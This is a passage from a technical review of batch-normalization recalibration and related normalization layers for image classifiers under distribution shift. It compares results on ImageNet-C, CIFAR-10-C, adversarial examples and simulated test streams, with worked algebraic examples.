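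Vianna and colleagues report results similar to the competing methods on balanced batches and better ones on imbalanced batches.

Recalibration under label shift also does harm outside the corruption benchmarks. Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, trained networks on one of three collections of leaf photographs and tested them on another. The score was macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and weights all classes equally. Recalibration on the new collection lowered ResNet-50's score in all six transfers, by 0.119 on average. EfficientNet-B0 lost 0.060 on average, and MobileNetV2 gained 0.013. The harm grew with the difference in class proportions between the two collections (rank correlation 0.62). The evidence is modest because the 18 points behind the correlation come from three pairs of collections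 and one training run per network. The collections also differ in background and lighting, and networks trained on two of the three did poorly even on test images from the same collection.

Other adaptation methods have the same weakness. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested 13 popular domain adaptation methods on more than 500 pairs of training and test distributions, and found that failures under changed class proportions were more widespread than earlier work had reported.

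### Positions that change differently

The activations $x_1$ and $x_2$ now come from two positions in one channel. Only $x_1$ depends on the class. It is centred at 2 for the negative class and 6 for the positive class, while $x_2$ is centred at 4 for both. The classifier predicts "positive" if $x_1$ exceeds 4.

Suppose a corruption sets $x_2$ to zero in every image. The frozen classifier ignores $x_2$, so its error stays at 2.3%. The channel's mean over both positions, however, falls from 4 to 2, and recalibration replaces $x_1$ with

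$$\tilde x_1 = \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t}\,(x_1 - 2) + 4,$$

where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$ are the channel's standard deviations before and after the corruption. The centre of the negative class, $x_1 = 2$, lands exactly on 4, the decision boundary. The classifier therefore gets half of that class wrong, and about 25% of all images.

Burns and Steinhardt use variances of 1 and ½ here, which omit the spread between the two classes and between the two positions. Including that spread changes the variances to 3 and 6.5, and the factor in front of the bracket from 1.41 to 0.68. The result for the negative class doesn't change, because the bracket is zero at the centre of that class.

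The matching experiment blacks out a border a quarter of the image's length wide, so only the central 25% of each image's area remains. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test images with a black border | Frozen | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 22.6 | 11.8 |

Most of the accuracy loss comes from the missing content, since the frozen network scores 94.8% and 63.8% on the full images. Recalibration removes another 11 to 13 points. Burns and Steinhardt plotted the activations of one channel after the first BN layer and one after the 21st. The border was darker than a normal input after the first layer and brighter after the 21st. In both, the new statistics moved the average back towards normal by rescaling the centre, which had been closer to its proper values before. Occlusion in the study of cooperating vehicles described earlier is a more realistic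 case of the same problem, and the correction often made results worse there too.

### Images that change differently

The make-up of a test set can also change without label shift. In the third construction, the class proportions stay fixed, but the problem remains, even when the layer normalizes each class separately.

Suppose the activations of the negative class come from two equally large groups of images, one centred at −9 and one at −1, each with standard deviation 1. The classifier again uses the sign of $x$. Only the group at −1 causes errors, and the error on the class is 7.9%. If the group at −9 grows to three quarters of the class at test time, the frozen error falls to 4.0%, because the group at −1 has become rarer.

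The class mean, however, falls from −5 to −7 and its variance from 17 to 13. Recalibration applies

$$\tilde x = \sqrt{\tfrac{17}{13}}\,(x+7) - 5,$$

which moves the group at −1 to about +1.9, on the wrong side of zero. The classifier now gets 95% of that group wrong, and the error on the class rises to 24%. A change in the size of one group has shifted the activations of another group that had not changed.

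Burns and Steinhardt found a counterexample in clean test images. They trained their CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks on random crops, made by padding each image with zeros and cutting out a piece, so some training images have a black edge that test images lack. In one filter of the first BN layer, the black edges produced a spike of activations that almost disappeared without cropping. This lowered the channel's mean, so recalibration raised all the other activations.

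The fix is to apply the training augmentations to the test images when computing the new statistics, then classify the original images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Frozen | Recalibrated | Recalibrated with training alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.8 | 92.8 | 94.8 |
| TinyImageNet, clean | 63.8 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet, clean | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7 | 40.1 | 41.8 |

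The repair removes nearly all of the accuracy loss on clean images. But it is not a safe default, because of the loss on ImageNet-C reported earlier. The black edges explain the losses on the two small datasets, but Burns and Steinhardt do not identify a similar cause for ImageNet.

### How much irregularity the correction tolerates

Real corruptions never follow $ax+b$ exactly, so the practical question is how quickly the correction deteriorates. Burns and Steinhardt prove a bound for a single activation. Let $x' = ax + b + \varepsilon$ with $a>0$, where the irregular part $\varepsilon$ averages zero, is uncorrelated with $x$ and never exceeds $r$ in size. In units of the clean standard deviation $\sigma$, the recalibrated value $\hat z$ then differs from the clean value $z$ by at most

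$$|\hat z - z| \le 2\,|z|\,\delta + \delta\,(1+2\delta), \qquad \delta = \frac{r}{a\sigma} < 1.$$

The bound depends on the size of the irregular part relative to $a$. For $\sigma=1$, $z=1$ and an irregular part of at most 0.05, the bound is about 0.16 if the corruption leaves the scale unchanged ($a=1$) and 0.32 if it halves the activations ($a=0.5$), because dividing by the smaller standard deviation restores the signal but also magnifies the irregular part. The theorem covers one layer, and it gives no guarantee when the irregular part is as large as the signal, as it is under a black border.

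### New photographs, new viewpoints and new styles

Several test sets differ from ImageNet in ways other than added noise, blur or weather. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by imitating the procedure used for the original test set. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. ObjectNet shows objects from unusual viewpoints and on unusual backgrounds. ImageNet-R contains paintings, drawings and other artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Stylized ImageNet gives the original images new textures.

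The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50, except on ImageNet-A, where Nado and colleagues used DenseNet-121 because the dataset is designed so that a ResNet-50 scores zero.

| Test set | Frozen | Recalibrated | Change | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2 | 60.9 | −2.3 | Burns and Steinhardt |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.0 | 58.3 | −3.7 | Nado and colleagues |
| ImageNet-A | 1.80 | 1.87 | +0.07 | Nado and colleagues |
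| ObjectNet | 21.8 | 24.0 | +2.2 | Schneider and colleagues |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | +3.1 | Burns and Steinhardt |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 40.1 | +3.9 | Schneider and colleagues |

Recalibration seems to have nothing to correct on ImageNetV2. Schneider and colleagues found that accuracy under recalibration only approached that of the frozen network as the batch grew, just as on the original test images. They also cite an analysis that traces most of the accuracy drop on this set to a statistical bias in how its makers selected the photographs. When Burns and Steinhardt applied the image alterations used in training while computing the statistics, accuracy rose to 63.8%, slightly above the frozen network. The loss in their experiment therefore came from preparing images differently for training and testing, and had little to do with the new photographs.

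ImageNet-A and ObjectNet contain difficult changes that a mean and a variance barely capture. Schneider and colleagues conclude that networks struggle on these sets mainly because of the features they learned to rely on. Unusual viewpoints also affect each ObjectNet image differently, so a batch has no common shift to remove.

The gains are largest on the two sets that change style and texture, which Burns and Steinhardt take as support for the view that recalibration works like style transfer. They compare relative gains, which are 23% on ImageNet-C and 43% on Stylized ImageNet. In percentage points, ImageNet-C gains more, 8.8 against 3.1, and Stylized ImageNet gains barely more than ObjectNet. The style-transfer view therefore explains why accuracy rises on these sets better than it explains how much. One reason may be that the images in Stylized ImageNet and ImageNet-R vary in style, so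 one mean and one variance per channel can undo only what the styles have in common.

Schneider and colleagues also recalibrated seven networks trained for robustness and measured gains between 1.8 and 5.3 points on ImageNet-R. The standard ResNet-50 needed more than 32 images to benefit.

Recalibration can improve calibration while lowering accuracy, which doesn't help a user who needs correct labels. For a single ResNet-50 on ImageNetV2, Nado and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 0.085 with frozen statistics and 0.065 with recomputed ones. For an ensemble of ten networks, recalibration increased the error from 0.020 to 0.026.

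### Networks trained on very large collections

Recalibration can also fail to help on ordinary corruptions if the training data was broad enough. It lowers the mean corruption error (mCE) of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. When Schneider and colleagues repeated the test with the same architecture pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the mCE barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6. For a larger version with the same pretraining, it rose from 45.7 to 47.3.

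Nado and colleagues found that recalibration lowered the ImageNet-C accuracy of Noisy Student, an EfficientNet trained with 300 million extra images. They suspect that many of those images already resembled the corrupted ones, in which case the frozen training statistics would describe corrupted images better than statistics from a small test batch.

### Adversarial examples

Benz and colleagues also recalibrated networks on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny pixel changes chosen by an attacker. They report that robustness to the attack fell, but give no figures. They attribute this to the difference between natural corruption, which is an average case, and an attack, which is designed to find the worst case.

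Awais, Shamshad and Bae found the opposite in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020). They replaced the frozen statistics with those of the attacked batch and measured accuracy under several attacks. One was projected gradient descent, which changes an image in many small steps to increase the network's error while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

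| Dataset and network | Clean, frozen | Clean, batch statistics | Attacked, frozen | Attacked, batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 23.1 | 46.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 53.7 | 57.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 62.7 | 63.5 | 4.4 | 19.0 |

Direct measurements in a ResNet-20 showed that the attack moved the statistics away from the stored values, and that channels that moved in one batch tended to move similarly in others. So attacked images share part of their shift, which is the condition under which new statistics help.

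The results may conflict because of which network the attack targets. An attacker computes the pixel changes for one particular network. If that network uses frozen statistics and the test then switches to batch statistics, the attack may weaken simply because the network has changed slightly. A conclusive test would let the attacker compute the changes against the network with batch statistics. The source of the statistics may matter too, because Benz and colleagues recalibrate on a set of representative images while Awais and colleagues use the batch being classified. Until a conclusive test shows whether recalibration protects against attacks, it should not be relied on as a defence. Recalibrating on a shared batch would also let an attacker who can submit images to it influence the labels of other people's images.

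### Steady corruptions and the conditions to check

Schneider and colleagues argue for adaptation on the grounds that in many applications, though not all, a system faces one constant corruption. This responds to many of these counterexamples and is a good answer to the objection that different images shift differently.

It does not answer the other two objections, as their own examples of factory quality inspection and medical scanners show. Dirt on a factory camera can cover the same spots in every picture, which makes it steady over time but uneven across positions, like the black border. For medical scanners, Vianna and colleagues used liver ultrasound images that one machine had recorded with consistent settings, so the source was very steady. But 69% of those images showed fatty liver, against 84% of the training images. In the calculation above, a difference of that size would lower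 accuracy only slightly, but a screening programme in which few patients are ill could differ from its training data far more.

*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) lists three conditions on which test-time adaptation may depend: one type of shift, a batch of images at a time, and a uniform mix of classes. The counterexamples lead to a longer list for recalibration:

- All images behind one set of statistics have the same corruption at a similar strength.
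- The classes appear in roughly the same proportions as in training. If they don't, freezing the deep layers limits the harm.
- The corruption affects the whole picture. Averaging many test images pixel by pixel would reveal a fixed border or smear.
- The change concerns contrast, noise, texture or style. New viewpoints, backgrounds or kinds of object offer little to correct.
- Recalibration on clean images costs little accuracy. A loss there points to a difference between training and test preparation.

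The class mix is the hardest of these to check without labels. The network's own predictions give an estimate, but corruption makes them unreliable. The size of the shift in the statistics doesn't show whether the class mix has changed, because a large shift could also come from the corruption. Schneider and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to measure the effect of a corruption, while Vianna and colleagues use it to measure a channel's sensitivity to single classes. Burns and Steinhardt therefore doubt that users can tell in practice whether the assumption holds, and they advise particular caution where mistakes are costly.

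A small labelled sample from the place of use avoids most of this difficulty. The user classifies it with frozen and with new statistics and compares the two accuracies. If only one of the two versions is correct on a quarter of 300 images, the standard error of the accuracy difference is about three percentage points. A sample of this size is enough to detect the gains of around ten points on ImageNet-C or the losses under black borders, but not the differences of two or three points on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The sample has to match the class mix expected in use, and the user has to repeat the comparison when that mix or the corruption changes.

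## Experiments that retrain the same network with another normalization layer

Recalibration needs a batch of test images that share one corruption and contain roughly the usual mix of classes. GN, LN and IN compute their statistics within each image, so a user who can't collect such a batch could train the network with one of them instead. Several groups have tested this by training the same architecture with different normalization layers.

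### What normalization within one image cancels

Suppose a corruption changes all activations in one group of one image by the same scale and offset, $x' = ax+b$ with $a>0$. GN computes its mean and standard deviation on the changed activations, so the change cancels exactly, by the same calculation as for recalibrated BN. For BN, $a$ and $b$ must be the same in all images but may differ between channels, whereas for GN they must be the same in all channels of the group but may differ between images. LN requires them to be the same in all channels, because its single group contains every channel.

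If the corruption instead adds a separate offset $d_c$ to each channel, GN subtracts only the group's average offset $\bar d$. An error of $d_c-\bar d$ remains in channel $c$, and the group's standard deviation also changes.

The table shows both cases for a group of two channels, each with two positions. Channel 1 responds to green and channel 2 to blue. The clean picture shows the sea.

| Picture | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | GN output, channel 1 | GN output, channel 2 | IN output, either channel |
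|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea, clean | 0, 2 | 4, 6 | −1.34, −0.45 | 0.45, 1.34 | −1, 1 |
| Sea, all activations halved and raised by 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45 | 0.45, 1.34 | −1, 1 |
| Sea, green tint raises channel 1 by 4 | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Meadow, clean | 4, 6 | 0, 2 | 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45 | −1, 1 |

GN cancels the common change in the second row but not the tint in the third. With the tint, its output no longer shows that the picture is more blue than green. Recalibrated BN would cancel the tint if all test images had it, because the new mean of channel 1 would also be 4 higher.

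IN cancels both changes, but it also gives the sea and the meadow the same output. It subtracts each channel's average level in the image, whether that level comes from a corruption or from the scene. The affine parameters can't restore the difference, because they are the same for every image.

| Change in the activations | Frozen BN | Recalibrated BN | GN and LN | IN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scale and offset per channel, the same in all images | remains | cancels | remains | cancels |
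| One scale and offset per image, the same in all channels | remains | remains | cancels | cancels |
| A separate scale and offset for each channel of each image | remains | remains | remains | cancels |
| A separate offset at each position | remains | remains | remains | remains |

In vision transformers, LN normalizes each patch separately, so it cancels a change shared by all entries of a patch's vector, even if the change differs between patches. These results do not cover information that the corruption has destroyed. They also hold only in a layer where the change has exactly the stated form, and real corruptions mix several forms.

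### Results on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Schneider and colleagues compared BN with GN and with Fixup, a way of initializing a residual network's weights so that it can train without normalization layers. They trained the GN and Fixup networks for 100 epochs, with batches of 256 images and the original code for each method, but used pretrained BN networks from torchvision. Benz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with GN and IN on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

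The table puts both sets of results together. Lower is better for mCE, and higher is better for accuracy.

| Test set and score | Network | No normalization | BN, frozen | GN | IN | BN, recalibrated | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, mCE | ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 76.7 | 72.4 | – | 62.2 | Schneider and colleagues |
| ImageNet-C, mCE | ResNet-101 | 68.2 | 69.0 | 67.6 | – | 59.1 | Schneider and colleagues |
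| ImageNet-C, mCE | ResNet-152 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 | – | 58.0 | Schneider and colleagues |
| ImageNet-C, accuracy (%) | ResNet-18 | – | 33.7 | 35.1 | 30.0 | – | Benz and colleagues |
| ImageNet-C, accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 | – | 40.2 | 43.6 | 34.4 | – | Benz and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10-C, accuracy (%) | ResNet-18 | – | 73.9 | 80.5 | 81.2 | 84.3 | Benz and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10-C, accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 | – | 74.0 | 82.4 | 83.2 | 83.1 | Benz and colleagues |

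GN beats frozen BN in all seven rows, but its lead on ImageNet-C is small. With ResNet-50, the lead is 4.3 points of mCE in one study and 3.4 points of accuracy in the other. These results agree closely, since the GN network of Benz and colleagues has an mCE of 71.5. With ResNet-18, the lead is only 1.4 points of accuracy. A different training run can change accuracy by nearly that much, since the frozen BN ResNet-50 of Benz and colleagues is a point more accurate than torchvision's.

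In the three networks tested by Schneider and colleagues, recalibrated BN has an mCE 7 to 10 points lower than GN. Benz and colleagues did not recalibrate their own ImageNet baselines, but the torchvision versions reached accuracies on corrupted images of 41.8% (ResNet-18) and 48.7% (ResNet-50) after recalibration with 32 images, well above GN.

On CIFAR-10-C the gain from GN and IN is much larger, between 6.6 and 9.2 points. In ResNet-50, IN matches recalibrated BN, with 83.2% accuracy against 83.1% and the same mCE of 57.6, although it classifies each image by itself. In ResNet-18, recalibrated BN leads by 3.1 points. IN is the best of the three unadapted networks on CIFAR-10-C but the worst on ImageNet-C, while GN beats frozen BN on both. Benz and colleagues describe the ImageNet-C results as the opposite trend, but this is true only of IN.

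### Group size and a harder dataset

Burns and Steinhardt varied the number of groups in GN, which moves from LN towards IN as the number increases. They trained a Wide ResNet-40-2 with each variant, keeping the architecture and all training settings the same. The last two columns give accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. All values are in per cent.

| Normalization | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet-C | Share kept, CIFAR | Share kept, TinyImageNet |
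|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN, frozen | 94.8 | 72.3 | 63.8 | 24.8 | 76 | 39 |
| BN, recalibrated | 92.8 | 83.6 | 60.3 | 40.1 | 90 | 66 |
| GN, 1 group (= LN) | 92.5 | 76.8 | 56.5 | 22.1 | 83 | 39 |
| GN, 4 groups | 93.3 | 78.2 | 59.3 | 23.2 | 84 | 39 |
| GN, 16 groups | 93.9 | 81.7 | 58.1 | 22.9 | 87 | 39 |
| IN with scale and shift | 93.5 | 81.4 | 45.3 | 17.0 | 87 | 38 |
| IN without scale and shift | 92.7 | 81.5 | 29.5 | 11.0 | 88 | 37 |

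On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rises from 76.8% to 81.7% as the number of groups increases, and IN does about as well as 16 groups. This order follows from the algebra if the CIFAR corruptions change channels differently, because smaller groups cancel more of these changes. With 16 groups, a layer of 32 channels has only two channels per group.

The prediction fails on TinyImageNet-C. Every method that normalizes within one image does worse than frozen BN, and the number of groups has little effect. All of them keep nearly the same share of their clean accuracy under corruption, between 37% and 39%, and only recalibrated BN keeps a much larger share. So GN, LN and IN do not themselves improve corruption robustness on this dataset, and their lower scores follow from lower clean accuracy.

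Burns and Steinhardt write in their caption for these results that GN and IN do worse than BN under distribution shift. On CIFAR-10-C this is true only of recalibrated BN, since frozen BN does worse than every other variant. They find the TinyImageNet results harder to interpret because the variants differ in clean accuracy. Both datasets support their more cautious conclusion that information from a batch can be important for robustness.

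The row with one group also shows the effect of replacing BN with LN on corrupted images. LN is 4.5 points better than frozen BN on CIFAR-10-C and 2.6 points worse on TinyImageNet-C.

Nado and colleagues also replaced the normalization layer in a ResNet-20 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, but they tuned training more carefully, running 100 random trials to find new settings for each of BN, LN, IN, GN with two groups, and Fixup. Recalibrated BN clearly improved both accuracy and calibration under corruption. IN clearly improved calibration but lowered accuracy.

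They also varied the constant $\epsilon$ in the normalization formula. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a hundred times the usual setting for this network, IN had a lower expected calibration error than recalibrated BN but was notably less accurate. A large $\epsilon$ shrinks the normalized activations of any channel with a small variance, which probably makes the network's predictions less confident. Fixup did well on clean images but performed worse as the corruption became more severe, much as frozen BN did.

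The loss of accuracy with IN seems to contradict the other two groups' strong IN results on the same benchmark. The architectures differ, and ResNet-20 is by far the smallest, so IN may reduce accuracy more in a network with few channels. New training settings may also have helped the competing methods more than IN.

### Clean accuracy and training settings

A network that is less accurate on clean images starts from a lower accuracy on corrupted ones, so part of every comparison above reflects how well each variant trains. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, trained the same architectures with each of the four methods and without normalization. The next table compares their clean ImageNet accuracy for ResNet-50, in per cent, with that of two other research groups.

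| Measured by | BN | GN | LN | IN | No normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and He | 76.4 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 71.6 | – |
| Benz and colleagues | 76.5 | 74.7 | 71.1 | 68.0 | 71.6 |
| Schneider and colleagues | 76.1 | – | – | – | 75.8 |

The three BN networks are within half a point of each other, but the results in the other columns vary much more between studies. LN trails BN by 1.7 points in one study and by 5.5 in the other. With Fixup, which uses no normalization, Schneider and colleagues reached an error of 24.2%, while its inventors had reported 27.6% after shorter training. This 3.4-point gap is as large as GN's accuracy lead over BN on ImageNet-C. Any claim that one layer beats another by a few points therefore depends on whether each variant had enough training.

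IN's poor result on ImageNet-C may reflect its much lower clean accuracy. If the two papers by Benz and colleagues used similar ImageNet networks, IN keeps 51% of its clean accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 53% for frozen BN and 58% for GN. Relative to clean accuracy, IN would then be about as robust as frozen BN, and GN would have a modest advantage.

The formulas may explain why LN and IN train less well in convolutional networks. BN centres every channel on zero, so the ReLU after it zeroes some activations of each channel and keeps others. LN centres only the average of all channels. If one channel has activations of 0 and 2 and another has 10 and 12, LN turns them into −1.18 and −0.78 and into 0.78 and 1.18. The ReLU then removes the first channel and passes the second unchanged, so it adds no nonlinearity to either. The learned shift $\beta_c$ can counteract this, but training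 has to find suitable values and adjust them as the weights change. GN has the same problem within each group, and smaller groups reduce it.

IN avoids this problem because it centres each channel separately, but it discards the level of each channel, as in the sea and meadow example. Ten broad classes may be easy to separate without that information, while separating 200 or 1,000 classes takes more of it. This is consistent with Burns and Steinhardt's results on clean images, where IN without the learned scale and shift lowers accuracy by 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on TinyImageNet. With the scale and shift, the drops are 1 and 18 points.

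### Noise, fog and contrast

In their study of adversarial vulnerability, Benz and colleagues report that the effect of normalization depends on the type of corruption, which an average over 15 types does not show. A VGG16 without normalization was more robust to noise than the same network with any of the four normalization methods, but less robust to fog and changed contrast. The network with instance normalization (IN) was especially robust to changed contrast.

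The algebra explains the IN result. Lowering the contrast of an image pulls every pixel $p$ towards the image's average colour $m$, so $p' = k\,p + (1-k)\,m$ with $k$ between 0 and 1. A filter computes a weighted sum, and its output therefore moves towards its own average $\bar x$ over the image in the same way (apart from the edges):

$$x' = k\,x + (1-k)\,\bar x$$

The channel keeps its mean, and its standard deviation shrinks by the factor $k$. IN divides by that smaller standard deviation and returns exactly the clean value, so later layers receive the same input as for the clean image. In practice, rounding loses some of the detail, because at $k = 0.1$ the 256 brightness levels of a pixel shrink to about 26.

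GN corrects much less. The variance within a group includes the differences between the channels' averages, which the loss of contrast doesn't change. In the sea picture with $k=0.5$, the activations become 0.5 and 1.5 in channel 1 and 4.5 and 5.5 in channel 2. The difference between the two positions of a channel after GN falls from 0.89 to 0.49, which is close to the halving that would occur with no correction.

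Recalibrated BN falls in between because its variance includes the differences between whole images. If these differences make up a tenth of a channel's variance, recalibration restores the detail to 88% of its clean size at $k=0.5$, but to only 30% at $k=0.1$.

This doesn't explain why BN beats no normalization on fog and contrast, since the networks with and without BN both apply fixed functions to their activations at test time. Benz and colleagues attribute the difference to what the networks learn. Robust features still predict the class after small changes to the pixels, while non-robust features may not. In their view, normalization makes a network rely more on non-robust features. Noise mainly damages these, while fog and low contrast mainly damage the robust ones.

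Their support for this comes from three comparisons:

- Adversarially trained networks, which should rely on robust features, gain on noise and lose on fog and contrast, like the network without normalization.
- On ImageNet, a small adversarial attack left VGG16 with 15.6% accuracy without normalization and 6.0% with BN. For ResNet-50 the figures were 28.0% with none, 20.3% with GN, 19.5% with BN, 17.4% with LN and 13.7% with IN.
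- They measured how steady a network's response is under small disturbances with the average cosine similarity between the gradient of the loss $\ell$ at an image $x$ and at a slightly disturbed copy $x+\nu$, where $\nu$ is usually Gaussian noise. All four normalization methods lowered it.

The last measurement bears most directly on noise, because a network whose gradient changes direction quickly near each image responds erratically to random pixel changes. The argument about fog and contrast is weaker, because Benz and colleagues infer which features these corruptions damage from how networks behave on them, then use that inference to explain the same kind of behaviour. The breakdown by corruption covers only VGG16, so it can't show whether GN's lead on ResNet-50 comes mainly from noise.

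Higher resistance to noise doesn't guarantee a lower mean corruption error (mCE). Hendrycks and Dietterich found that BN improved the mCE of VGG-19, while Schneider and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 did better with Fixup than with frozen BN. Fixup and longer training may have given the ResNet-50 an advantage that a plain VGG network lacks.

### Is batch normalization the cause?

Schneider and colleagues conclude that batch normalization itself is not the reason networks are susceptible to corruption. This fits their suspicion that the weights of other networks absorb the shift.

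Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruption types and severities of ImageNet-C into one mixed test set, which leaves recalibration little to correct. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, in per cent, on this set, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, and these results support the conclusion.

| Test set | BN, frozen | BN, recalibrated | GN | No normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, mixed | 38.9 | 39.1 | 42.7 | 43.2 |
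| ObjectNet | 21.8 | 24.0 | 29.2 | 28.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.8 | 35.0 |

The BN network loses 37.2 points from clean images to the mixed set, and the Fixup network loses 32.6, so the drop without BN is still about seven eighths as large.

A rearrangement of the formulas makes this unsurprising. Frozen BN is a fixed straight-line function of each activation, with a slope $s$ and an offset $t$. If the filter before it has weights $w$ and bias $k$, the two steps together give

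$$s\,(w\cdot p + k) + t = (s\,w)\cdot p + (s\,k+t),$$

which is a single filter with different weights. Every network with frozen BN is therefore equivalent to some network without normalization. Both kinds have weights fitted to the activations of clean images. The BN network keeps the expected mean and variance as separate numbers that a user can replace, and the Fixup network has only its weights. The result of Nado and colleagues, that Fixup degrades much like frozen BN, is what this equivalence would suggest.

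It also means the remaining difference between the two networks comes from training, which gave them different weights. GN and Fixup perform almost equally on the mixed set and on ObjectNet, although only GN normalizes anything at test time. So normalization within the image explains little of GN's lead over frozen BN on these two sets. On ImageNet-R, however, GN is 3.8 points ahead of Fixup, perhaps because GN can cancel style changes that differ between images.

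Recalibrated BN's lead of 10 points over GN also depends on the other images in the batch. When the statistics of a single test image are blended with the frozen statistics, ResNet-50 with BN has an mCE of 71.4, nearly level with GN and Fixup.

The claim about absorbed shifts is harder to test because a network without BN has no stored statistics to replace. The percentile method of Mehrbod and colleagues comes closest to a test. It gained 2.4 points in a GN network, while recalibration gained 11.5 in a BN network, which agrees with the suggestion that the shift is harder to fix without BN. But the GN network started at 55.7% accuracy and the BN network at 41.6%, so the GN network also had less to recover. This 14-point gap is several times GN's lead in the controlled experiments, which suggests that the networks differ in more than their normalization layers.

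### Training with exchanged statistics

If the weights carry the expected statistics, another approach is to train them to tolerate a wider range. In *CrossNorm and SelfNorm for Generalization Under Distribution Shifts*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2021) object that methods such as BN and IN assume the same distribution in training and testing. Their CrossNorm swaps each channel's mean and variance between feature maps, the grids of activations inside the network.

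In the notation of the $ax+b$ model, a channel with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$ that receives the values $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ becomes

$$x' = \frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}\,(x-\mu_A) + \mu_B,$$

so $a = \sigma_B/\sigma_A$ and $b = \mu_B - a\,\mu_A$. If a channel with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 receives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the result is $a=0.5$ and $b=0$, the same change as in the fog example.

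GN and IN are meant to remove changes in a channel's mean and variance whenever they occur. CrossNorm introduces such changes during training by exchanging these statistics between feature maps, so the network has to classify the same content under different statistics. Unlike IN, CrossNorm doesn't force the network to discard a channel's average level, but it makes that level a less reliable clue to the class. The exchange can only supply combinations of mean and variance that occur in the training images, so it should help less with corruptions that push the statistics far outside that range, such as heavy noise.

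## Simulated test streams with small, mixed or class-ordered batches

A network that recalibrates keeps changing with its input, so its accuracy depends on the order in which images arrive. Researchers usually test recalibration on thousands of shuffled images, in large batches, all with the same corruption at the same severity. Cameras and websites rarely supply images this way, so researchers also rearrange benchmark images into small, mixed or class-ordered batches and measure how much of the accuracy gain remains.

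### Why researchers reorder benchmark images

Maharana and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that goes through snow, rain and darkness in turn. The network receives no labels and no signal when the conditions change, and it processes each batch only once. Filming and labelling every such sequence would be expensive, but a program can simulate one in seconds by reordering the images of ImageNet-C.

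A network that doesn't adapt classifies each image the same way in any order, so any change in accuracy when the images are reordered comes from the adaptation method. Class-ordered streams still differ from video recorded from a car, in which consecutive frames show the same bus rather than different ones.

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, identify three conditions that bias batch statistics: small batches, a mix of corruption types, and classes that arrive unevenly. Small batches make the statistics imprecise, and uneven classes cause the label-shift problem shown in the earlier counterexamples.

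Mixed corruptions cause a separate error, because a single mean and variance are used for a batch that contains several distributions. In the fog example, the channel has a stored mean of 2 and a stored standard deviation of 1, and fog changes its actual mean and standard deviation to 1 and 0.5. Suppose noise changes them to 3 and 2, and half the batch is foggy and half noisy. The batch mean is then 2, the same as the stored mean. The batch variance is the average variance within the two halves (2.125) plus the variance between their means (1), which gives a standard deviation of about 1.77.

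| Activation | Correct normalized value | Frozen statistics | Statistics of the mixed batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 in a foggy image | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.28 |
| 5 in a noisy image | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.70 |

Mixed statistics bring both activations closer to the correct value, but the one from the foggy image still has the wrong sign, so the ReLU sets it to zero.

The same limit appears in a whole network on the mixed version of ImageNet-C that Schneider and colleagues built. Recalibration lowered ResNet-50's error by only 0.2 points on this dataset, compared with 11.5 points when every batch contained a single corruption, and the GN and Fixup networks still had lower error.

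Mixing corruptions does less harm on CIFAR-10-C, where a running average still lowered the error by 12 points in Hu and colleagues' mixed stream. One reason may be that much of the gain on CIFAR comes from correcting the variance, which several corruptions may change in the same direction.

### Entropy minimization on top of recalibration

Most of the stream experiments use Tent, a method from 2021 that adds training to recalibration. Tent needs no labels because it trains on the entropy of the network's own predictions. For an image $x$ and a network with parameters $\theta$ that gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy is

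$$E(x;\theta) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33, and 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.67. Lower entropy means a more confident prediction. Tent processes each batch in three steps:

1. Normalize the batch with its own statistics and predict the classes.
2. Compute the average entropy of the predictions.
3. Change the affine parameters $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ by one gradient step that lowers the entropy, and keep them for the next batch.

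Tent trains the affine parameters of the normalization layers and keeps all other weights fixed. In a network with GN or LN, it does nothing else, because these layers store no statistics to recalibrate.

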